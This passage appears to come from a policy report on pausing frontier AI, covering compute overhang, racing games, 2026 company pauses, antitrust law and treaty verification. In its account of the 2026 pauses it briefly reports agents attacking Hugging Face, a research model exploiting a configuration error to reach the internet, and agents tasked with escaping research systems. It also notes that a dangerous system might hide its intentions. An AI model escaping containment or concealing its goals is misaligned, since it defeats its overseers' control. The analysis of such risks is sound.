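In this model, an "early" pause still begins only when AI has fully automated software engineering. Members of the AI Futures Project give median dates for this milestone from 2027 to 2030. They are confident that aggressive slowing should start by the time AI reaches it, but they disagree about starting sooner. Slowing earlier would mostly postpone the milestone and add less time after it, when they expect more of the danger. But a government that waits for the milestone may recognize it too late or change its mind, so all the members would begin with moderate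 trials.

### What happens to the unused compute

If chips accumulate during a pause, companies catch up faster afterwards, so fewer benefits are lost. Critics fear that this overhang of chips also makes the pause dangerous.

Gan tests this by assuming that safety research achieves nothing and that a 12-month pause starts at the beginning. The company's compute quadruples in that year. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the company resumes work twice as fast as before. Its next improvement comes a full year late, but it builds the final system only 5.2 months late. Benefits that depend on the most capable AI would therefore be delayed by less than half the length of the pause.

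The pause adds danger while the company waits and removes some afterwards, because the company spends less time with each of the later, more dangerous models:

- hazard added during the wait: 12 × 0.00235 = 0.028
- hazard avoided afterwards: 0.201
- change in total hazard: 0.028 − 0.201 = −0.173

Total hazard falls from 1.386 to 1.213, so the risk falls from 75% to about 70%, even though nobody has learned anything. But a pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the company spends the year with a more dangerous model. A pause that starts in month 15 raises it by 7.7 percentage points.

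The early pause helps only because Gan assumes that each step to a stronger model is equally dangerous at any speed. These steps contribute 0.693, half of the original hazard, and after the pause the company takes all of them at least 35% faster than it would have without one. If the danger of a step rose in proportion to its speed, the faster steps would add at least 0.24 to the hazard, more than the 0.173 the pause removes. The risk would then rise to at least 76%, and the critics would be right about overhang.

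A regulator could prevent the rush by limiting the share of compute that companies may use for capability research after the pause. The policies that keep both promises do this, and companies use the extra chips for safety or customers. But the final system would then arrive 12 months late instead of 5.2, postponing its benefits by almost seven more months.

Longer pauses make the overhang much larger. If compute kept doubling every six months, it would grow 16-fold in two years and 256-fold in four. The AI Futures Project therefore worries more about overhang after an international agreement, which could last for years, than after a pause in the United States alone.

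## Why companies and governments find it hard to agree on a pause

Forgone benefits are a large part of why governments find it hard to agree on an international pause. When one company or country pauses alone, a rival gains much of what the pausing side gives up. The rival sells the better models, wins the contracts and hires the researchers. Each side therefore hopes to continue while the other pauses.

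### Why continuing pays

Suppose two AI companies each decide whether to pause for a year. The payoffs in the table combine everything a company cares about, including its profits and its chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

| Choices | Payoffs | Payoffs with an expected penalty of 2 for continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 8 each | 8 each |
| One continues alone | 9 for that company, 2 for the one that paused | 7 and 2 |
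| Both continue | 5 each | 3 each |

Without a penalty, a company does better by continuing, whatever its rival does. It gets 9 instead of 8 if the rival pauses, and 5 instead of 2 if the rival continues. If both companies reason this way, they get 5 each, when they could have had 8 each by pausing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose a company would get 5 units of benefit by continuing development but only 2 by pausing alone. It loses 3 by pausing, while its rival gains 4, so the two companies together gain 1. An appraiser who estimates what the whole world loses from a pause will therefore understate what a company loses by pausing alone.

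Now suppose that continuing carries an expected penalty of 2, for example a 50% chance of a fine worth 4. If its rival pauses, a company gets 8 by pausing and 7 by continuing, so it should pause. If the rival continues, the company gets 2 by pausing and 3 by continuing, so it should continue too. Its best choice therefore depends on the probability, q, that it thinks the rival will pause. Pausing yields 8q + 2(1 − q) on average and continuing yields 7q + 3(1 − q), so pausing is better when q is above one-half.

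The larger the penalty, the less a company needs to trust its rival in order to pause. At a penalty of 2.5, it should pause if it sees more than a 25% chance that its rival will too, and above 3 it should pause whatever its rival does. If the penalty is below 1, it should not pause even if it trusts its rival completely.

Some heads of AI companies have said in public that they would like everyone to pause. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that all his competitors would pause too. "I think so," Hassabis said. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the exchange as a sign that each company would slow down if its rivals did. But the exchange shows only that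 both men prefer a pause by everyone (8) to a race (5), as any company in the example would. Neither said what he would do if he could keep going while his rivals paused (9).

### What racing models add

Economists and philosophers have built more detailed versions of this game, mostly to find out when competitors would choose to slow down. In an early version, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team decides once how much care to take, and a careless team is faster but more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. The danger grows with the number of teams and the hostility between them. It also grows when teams know more about each other's progress, because a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut safety work to stay ahead.

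Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors increase the danger because each firm shifts resources from safety to speed. Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though each expects to lose by building AGI. In a UChicago Harris article (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some executives warn about AI while building it as fast as they can. It also gives them a selfish reason to want binding rules for the whole industry, which would spare them from sacrificing safety to keep up.

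The same model gives some support to acting alone, because if one firm can convince the others that it will slow down, they should slow down too. However, Gan (2026) finds in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that rivals only partly match the slowdown, and that their response depends on how the prize for winning works. He puts three companies into the scenario he used to compare pacing rules. When they race, development again takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, it takes 69 months and the risk is about 4%.

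Gan attributes about two-thirds of that difference in risk to the contest for first place. The rest arises because each company ignores the danger that its speed creates for the others. If racing carried a 25% risk instead of 75%, the contest would explain less than half of the difference. He also considers an extreme form of open source, in which every company publishes its discoveries immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, so the companies would slow to the speed of the common rule without an agreement. But real companies publish late and selectively, and what they publish also helps foreign rivals.

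The 69-month figure is a poor guide to how long society should wait, because Gan's common rule serves the companies' interests and leaves out what their customers would lose from the delay. Someone who also counted those forgone benefits would probably choose a faster pace.

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that each decide when to permanently stop developing AI. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point. If they find out only after a long delay, they may race until a disaster occurs, because a firm that stops first could fall far behind before its rival responds. Shorter delays help, but they also give each firm a reason to wait for the other to stop first. As in the penalty example, trust also matters. Firms with little confidence that their rival is rational always race. With moderate confidence, they may race or stop immediately, and with high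 confidence, they are very unlikely to race forever.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and resume AI development while safety research advances at a steady rate. Suppose profits grow by 4% a year when both firms develop AI at full speed, and safety research moves half as fast. If both firms slow down to match it, their profits grow by 2% a year. Developing at full speed adds two percentage points of growth, so the firms are better off slowing down together if full speed carries more than a 2% yearly chance of a disaster that ends both businesses.

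That is a low bar for anyone who takes AI catastrophe seriously, but two firms may still race even when both would gain from pacing. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms always race when the danger is low, may either race or pace when it is moderate, and no longer race without limit when it is high. The firms in their model care only about profits. Executives who also cared about the other people a disaster would kill should be willing to slow down at a lower level of danger.

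Pacing becomes harder when a firm can hide its best models, because it can build up a larger lead before its rival reacts. Companies can respond to each other for as long as development lasts, so openness is more likely to help them keep to an agreement. It may do harm in a final sprint, when nobody has time to react. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman find that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose once and cannot respond to each other. People do seem to respond to each other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players tended to repeat their opponent's last choice between safe and unsafe development.

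### How long two countries could keep to a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. The follower would take a year to catch up if the leader stopped, because about 80% of its progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. The leader can therefore pause for up to a year without an agreement. If it spends that year on safety research, the global risk of catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. If both countries pause for the year, the risk falls to 27%, only two percentage points lower.

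An agreement is valuable mainly because it allows a longer pause. When both countries pause for two years, the risk falls to 7%. All these figures apply only if the first country to finish developing its AI also ends the danger from the other country's AI. If the second country continues developing its AI anyway, the risk after a two-year joint pause is 79%.

A leader that slows down alone can also raise the global risk. If the follower is racing, a domestic risk ceiling raises that risk from 80% to 97%, and a rule that restricts AI research to older models raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader near the end, so the follower can catch up with dangerous models of its own.

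Even a joint pause becomes harder to keep up over time. Both countries go on adding chips, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats can catch up. The follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's position in secret if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year, and 5.7 months if it started after two. This leaves the leader less time to notice and respond, so the two countries have to spend more on monitoring each other. In Gan's main example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them after about 19 months.

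The payoffs in that example have the same order as those of the two companies. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race, while one that cheats successfully gets 3.2. At the start, a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to make cheating unattractive:

0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 = 2.5

This might not reassure a government, since a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. The agreement could last nearly 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but the countries would never sign it if monitoring cost twice as much. If both countries promised to do the same safety research, that would extend the agreement to more than 25 months, because each would have more to lose by breaking it.

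Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, so the 19 months is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. His results change greatly when he uses the risks from his own scenario. Racing is then so deadly at first that the leader would rather stay paused even if a rival cheated, so its threat to resume would not deter cheating. The agreement can hold only between about month 6 and month 10. If racing at full speed carried a 25% risk, the countries would gain so little from cooperating that the agreement could hold for only a few days.

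The finding that similar rivals have more trouble agreeing is more reliable, because it follows from how quickly a country that cheated could catch up. If the follower were still six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and the countries could not agree at the baseline cost of monitoring. Better protection against theft would give the leader more time, with almost three months added if the follower copied the leader at half the rate.

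### The pauses that companies have made

No leading company adopted the six-month pause that the 2023 letter requested, and no government imposed one. Anthropic's safety policy used to commit it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge, and under the new version it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). As in the two-company example, a company that pauses with a rival close behind risks ending up with the 2, while one that is well ahead can stop for a while and still be in front.

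Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some of their work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

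OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it restarted reinforcement learning and its internal use of frontier models on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found unknown flaws in widely used software that let them reach the live internet, and engineers then fixed those flaws. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, when it also said that it had tightened security and barred internet access (BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). A rival waiting to see whether OpenAI had resumed would have learned of it three weeks late, a kind of delay that makes pacing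 harder in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

The reports don't include estimates of what was lost in any of these pauses. In September, OpenAI paused only training and internal use, so customers could keep using its existing models. At most, they would have waited 11 days longer for its next models, and they could have used a competitor's in the meantime. The pause also gave OpenAI better security, which may well have made up for the losses.

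These pauses show that a company will stop briefly, without waiting for its rivals, when its own systems have caused trouble. An incident gives that company its own reason to stop, because carrying on could bring lawsuits, angry customers or another attack. The pauses are much weaker evidence about whether companies would accept a year's delay to reduce a risk that everyone shares. The latest delay is a partial exception, since Anthropic postponed its next main training run until January as part of Amodei's plan for pacing.

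### How executives and governments responded

Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk all supported Amodei's September call for pacing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not. He suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If he means that each company can judge when to wait, his answer works for dangers that the company itself would suffer, but not for the danger that its speed creates for others.

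The US government chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, and he expects the companies to race as fast as before. In his simulation, even requiring every company to use a quarter of its computing power for safety would lower the risk only from 75% to about 54%, because the companies would still be racing.

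A few days earlier, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington, the two governments had announced regular talks on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The talks are for exchanging views on risks and benefits, according to the official statements presented in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Washington calls them the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred word for AI, while Beijing calls them the AI Dialogue.

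Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. According to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump had been reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, Trump said at the same summit that AI was almost entirely good but needed care, and that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use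 AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that they also agreed on basic safety rules, but this is a single unconfirmed report.

None of these steps limits how fast either country develops AI. A warning channel could still make a later pause easier, because governments that report incidents to each other learn how far they can trust those reports. Other American policies could make a pause harder. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Gan's model implies that slowing a rival's research gives the leader more time to pause safely, but it leaves out the possibility that the rival will then refuse to negotiate. Trump and Xi expected to meet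 again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Competition law

Companies could also break the law by agreeing to pause together. The United States and the European Union forbid agreements between competitors that restrict competition, which can include agreements to develop technology more slowly. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to hold back devices that reduce pollution, and they settled the case. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

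Those agreements harmed the public. AI companies would say that theirs protected it, but American courts might not accept that defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Even a public offer to slow down if others do could be legally risky, since the Federal Trade Commission has treated invitations to collude as unlawful.

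Companies have several ways to pursue a pause without breaking competition law. Each can pause on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. They can jointly ask the government for a rule, since American law protects such requests as political speech, or ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular agreement. Congress could also write an exemption. Competition law is therefore a serious obstacle to a private agreement but a small one to a government-ordered pause. This may be why Amodei wants companies to agree on limits with government help.

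Regulators have good reason to be careful about a pause. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect the leading companies. If those companies stopped improving their models and a rule kept newcomers from overtaking them, they could charge more for their existing models. Customers would then pay higher prices while waiting for better AI, and anyone appraising a pause should count both the higher prices and the delay.

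### A treaty that held and a moratorium that failed

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known case of lasting restraint. Governments agreed to phase out chemicals, used mainly in refrigerators and spray cans, that were destroying the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The treaty restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, so a country that kept making them alone could not expect to take over the whole market. Richer members also paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes. Scott Barrett, an economist whose work Gan draws on, argues that such treaties succeed when their terms make it worthwhile for each country to join and comply.

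The benefits countries gave up were also fairly small. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, so people could still have refrigerators. Nobody has a comparable substitute for more capable AI, although existing models would meet some of the demand.

Nuclear testing shows how a pause can fail. In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a ban. They had no treaty, no inspectors and no agreed penalties. By the end of 1959 the United States had declared itself free to resume, and France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb two months later. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed with almost no warning, and within two months it had exploded the most powerful bomb ever built. It must have been preparing for some time while still observing the moratorium. The United States resumed testing two weeks after the Soviet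 Union did.

The Soviet Union got a head start in resuming nuclear tests because each side could prepare in secret and expected little punishment for going first. In 1963 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain agreed to stop testing in the air, under water and in space, where others could detect an explosion from far away. They could still test underground, so they gave up much less than they would have under a full ban. An AI agreement that let companies keep improving and selling existing models would likewise reduce how much they gave up.

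### Why agreement may be easier than it looks

Many sceptics think the advantage of being first is so great that no treaty could outweigh it. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but fear even more that the other will get it first. This reasoning assumes that the winner would control its AI, since a country that lost control would gain nothing by being first.

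*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes that possibility in a game between two countries, where the harm from losing control can exceed the benefit of winning, and finds that self-interest can then favour a moratorium. The two-company example gives the same result. Suppose the 9 for continuing alone leaves out an added risk of a catastrophe with a payoff of zero. If that risk is above one-ninth, or about 11%, continuing alone is worth less than 8, and a company should pause if the other does, even if nobody would punish it for continuing.

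Fear of catastrophe gives a company less reason to pause if its rival continues. The company gets 2 from pausing and 5 from continuing, so it should continue unless joining the race would add more than a 60% chance of catastrophe. Each side therefore still needs some confidence that the other will pause. That confidence is easier to build between two governments than among a hundred, and Gan points out that rivals cooperate more readily when they are few and have a large common stake. An AI pause might need only two countries at first, whereas a climate treaty needs nearly every large economy.

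They could also begin with short pauses. If the United States has a one-year lead over China, it could pause for two months, invite China to do the same, and resume with most of its lead if China refused. This would test China's intentions while forgoing only modest benefits. The United States could not do this many times, because each pause that China didn't match would use up part of the lead, so the offer is best made while the lead is still large.

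How governments judge the danger may matter more than the design of the offer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, players who think the risk is low always race, however well they can observe each other. Trump has described AI as almost entirely good, which suggests he is close to thinking the risk is low. Another attack like the one on Hugging Face could change his mind, as the first one changed OpenAI's plans.

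## Checking and enforcing compliance with a pause

Even if two governments both feared an AI catastrophe, each would still need to know whether the other had stopped. In the two-company example, only a large enough expected penalty made continuing unattractive, and an enforcer can penalize only the violations it detects. The enforcer has to define the banned activity, find the chips, work out what people are using them for, look for secret projects, respond to violations and decide when the pause should end.

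Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* traces the search for technical checks to a paper written a month before the release of GPT-3 in 2020. Yonadav Shavit, whose work Gan cites as evidence that governments can monitor compute, proposed a more specific scheme in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training, developers would keep records of how they had trained it, and inspectors would compare the two. Governments would also track chips so that nobody could build up a large hidden stock.

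Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the most detailed plan for a full halt, MIRI's draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but accept that governments are not yet willing to.

### Defining what is banned

The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not use that definition to decide whether a company may start training a model, because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities but settle for limiting the number of operations in a training run, which inspectors can count.

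Under the treaty, companies training a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, which was near the frontier in August 2025, with about 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the maximum the treaty would allow.

The treaty's technical body could exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests, but inspectors would have to make sure a "medical" model was not a general-purpose one.

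A limit on training also does not cover improvements that need no training. A model can often give better answers if it computes for longer, and users may discover better ways to prompt it.

### Why a fixed limit on training weakens

Suppose a government bans training runs above 10^26 operations. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, then after two years a company can reach the same capability with a ninth as many operations. To hold capability constant, the government would have to lower the limit to about 1.1 × 10^25 operations by then, or to about 2.8 × 10^24 if efficiency improves sixfold a year.

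| Yearly improvement in methods | Equivalent limit after one year | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.6 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 5.3 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^23 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^22 |

The threefold figure, which Scher and colleagues use, comes from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months, or a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold improvement a year. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Barnett cites a very uncertain estimate for computer vision of one halving every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. Sixfold is above Ho and colleagues' range, but progress could speed up if AI does more of the research.

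Progress also comes in sudden jumps that these averages don't show. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is about two years of ordinary progress. If a government lowered its limit on a fixed schedule, a jump like that could leave the limit too high. If progress were slower than the schedule assumed, the government would ban harmless models and forgo their benefits.

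Better methods also make violations harder to find. About 3,200 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform 10^26 operations in a year, under the treaty's assumptions about chip speed. If methods improved threefold each year, after five years 13 chips could produce the same capability in that time, and inspectors would have to look for sites the size of an office rather than a warehouse.

The draft treaty would therefore ban research into better training methods for general-purpose AI. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep a limit on compute effective. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. However, about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and a person can devise a better method without a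 data centre.

### Finding the chips

Chips are easier to track than ideas. Under the draft treaty, countries would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

Intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. For small clusters, governments would have to rely on sales records, compulsory reports and tips. These methods work well when a government wants to find the chips, but much less well when it is hiding them.

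New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and producing them requires a machine that only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. But China is developing its own supply chain, so tracking new chips may increasingly depend on China's cooperation.

### Telling training from permitted use

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they have to determine whether its chips are serving customers or training a new model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of a data centre's perimeter and entrances as highly feasible within two years. The START nuclear treaty included similar monitoring. Perimeter monitoring can show whether anyone adds or removes chips, but not what the chips compute.

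With the methods of 2025, training large models requires much faster connections between chips than running them for customers does. Inspectors could require slow connections, which would let a company answer customers' questions but not train large models. They could also measure a data centre's power use or rerun some of the computations the company had declared. Slow connections would be a weaker safeguard if training methods came to need less communication between chips.

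Security features built into the chips could eventually replace many inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing features able to withstand a capable government that wanted to cheat but feared getting caught would take two to five years. Less secure versions might take only months. Getting new chips into use could take about four years, though they think engineers could retrofit existing chips in one or two years.

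In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that governments cannot yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. One approach would require special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides trusted to analyse the resulting records without revealing secrets. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume difficult conditions, including rapid progress in methods, training spread across many small sites, and secret military work that a treaty might also have to cover.

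Scher, who also worked on that study, nevertheless thinks the draft treaty could work now. The treaty would give inspectors continuous access to the chips and require owners to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check. Customers would lose the services those chips provide, so poor verification would raise the opportunity cost of the pause.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed, describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work.

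| Method | What exists today | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Basic versions are common, but stronger ones need development | Some existing chips may need replacing |
| Devices that read data passing between chips | Suitable devices and analysis need development | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors that measure power use, with repeated computations | Sensors and analysis need development | Inspectors need their own trusted computers |
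| Whistleblower programmes | Governments could start soon | They depend on how loyal the participants are |
| Interviews with staff | Governments could start soon | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies already do this | Other countries find it hard to check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think countries could probably evade checks based on chips and devices until engineers make substantial progress. A government that wanted to start a pause next year would therefore have to rely mainly on people to check compliance.

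Some pauses also need less checking than others. Gan notes that if all chips must serve customers, a regulator only has to check that nobody is using them to train or improve models. If companies may move research chips to safety work, the regulator also has to tell safety research from capability research, and the two can look very similar. In his simulation, the pause that is easier to check leaves about three times as much risk as the other, so a government may have to choose between a pause it can verify and one that would make people much safer.

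Watching for new training may also no longer be enough. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that the models of the time were not obviously capable of advancing superintelligence by doing research themselves. If Amodei is right that AI now helps build its successors, inspectors would also have to monitor what people ask existing models to do. That would be harder and intrude much more on ordinary users.

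### Looking for secret projects

The draft treaty would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. American and Chinese officials would also interview researchers, and both countries' intelligence agencies would keep looking for hidden sites.

Suppose that whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each have an independent 30% chance of exposing a secret project in time. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66%. That is about twice the 32% needed to deter cheating at the start of the two-country agreement in Gan's main example. But a government that staffed the project with loyal people would make both whistleblowing and interviews less likely to expose it, so the true chance would probably be lower.

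Any member could also request an inspection of a suspicious site. If the treaty's Executive Council approved the request, the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The council would decide by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to decide whether to treat the refusal as evidence of cheating.

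Small projects would be the hardest to find. A few researchers developing a different kind of AI might need only ordinary computers, and an intelligence agency would be much less likely to notice them than a large group with thousands of chips.

### Responding to violations

Under the draft treaty, an accused country would have five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or destroy the hardware, by military force if necessary, and the others would agree not to retaliate.

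Sanctions did not stop North Korea from pursuing nuclear weapons after it withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The threat of an airstrike might deter a weak country, but it is least credible against the United States and China, the two countries most able to build superintelligence, because neither could safely bomb the other. If one of them cheated, the other would be more likely to resume its own development than to attack.

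Enforcement could also start a war. If it raised the chance of a war that killed a billion people by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of deaths would be a million. By comparison, a one-year delay to medicine that would have prevented 1% of all deaths would result in 620,000 deaths. But a race to build superintelligence could also lead to war, so anyone weighing a pause should count only the difference between the two risks.

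Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would leave existing chips in use so that people could keep the benefits of current AI. As a result, a country that broke the treaty might be able to build superintelligence before others could stop it. If countries instead dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. That would give other countries much longer to react, but everyone would lose the AI services they already had.

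### Models that people have already downloaded

No government can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can copy them and run the model offline, and the developer can't switch those copies off.

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations and had published the weights of many. The draft treaty would let people keep using these models and would ban only large modifications to them.

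Open-weight models have stayed fairly close to the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. Since Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish the weights of leading models, six months is also a rough estimate of how far open-weight models trailed the frontier at the time. The gap changes with each release and depends on which abilities researchers compare.

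Published weights reduce the opportunity cost of a pause, because people can keep using those models whatever governments decide. They also limit how much safety a pause can provide, because a ban on new training would not remove a published model that turned out to be good at helping people make biological weapons. If governments wait longer before pausing, the models they can no longer withdraw will be more capable.

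### What enforcement would cost

The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, so inspecting data centres on a similar scale looks possible. The risk of leaks is probably a bigger drawback than the expense of inspections, because inspectors might examine code and data that companies and armed forces want to keep secret. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing those secrets, but engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of them.

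The rules would also reach well beyond the leading AI companies. A university with 24 H100s would have to register them and accept monitoring. It would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors for any run above 10^22 operations, a threshold that 16 of its chips could reach in about a week.

The draft treaty would ban research into more efficient AI chips and better ways to manufacture them. Scher and colleagues hope these restrictions will do negligible harm outside AI. However, manufacturers use some of the same processes to make smartphone chips, so the ban could also slow progress in other electronics. An estimate of forgone benefits that counted only delayed AI models would leave out this effect.

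Enforcement would also concentrate power. The United States and China could each veto the treaty's rules, and their council might be able to disable chips in other countries remotely. A hospital in Brazil could then lose its AI system because of a decision its government had no vote in. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting checks to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

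Scher and colleagues reply that going ahead with AI development would concentrate power even more. If a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would command the most powerful technology in the world. This reply is strong if such a system is close. If it is decades away, governments would have the new powers for a long time before those powers prevented anything.

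### Whether a pause could become permanent

In 2023, Barnett put the chance that society would restrict advanced AI indefinitely at between 10% and 50%. He meant restrictions that delay it by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. Governments might ban it outright, regulate it so strictly that nobody could build it, or keep extending a temporary pause. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany imposed a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a plan to close all its nuclear power plants.

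Barnett expects governments to extend a temporary AI pause by default. He doubts that companies required to prove their systems safe could do so within decades, because a dangerous system might hide its intentions. Fear of a sudden jump in capabilities from overhang would give governments another reason not to lift the pause.

Even a small chance that a pause will last much longer than planned could account for most of its opportunity cost. If a planned one-year pause had a 10% chance of lasting 20 years, the expected delay would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20, or 2.9 years. Assuming that the pause would end on time would understate the expected delay by almost two-thirds.

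Barnett also argues that a long pause would probably require a world government. Countries have failed to eliminate tax havens because each haven profits from attracting capital, and he expects a country that was alone in building advanced AI to profit far more. Training would also get cheaper. He thinks that 10^24 operations, which cost about $1 million when he wrote, could eventually be enough to train human-level AI. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years and training methods become 2.5 times as efficient each year, a run that costs $1 million today would cost about $2,500 in five years for the same result. He argues that governments would probably have to build a global police state to stop everyone who could afford that, and that the habits it created might outlast the pause.

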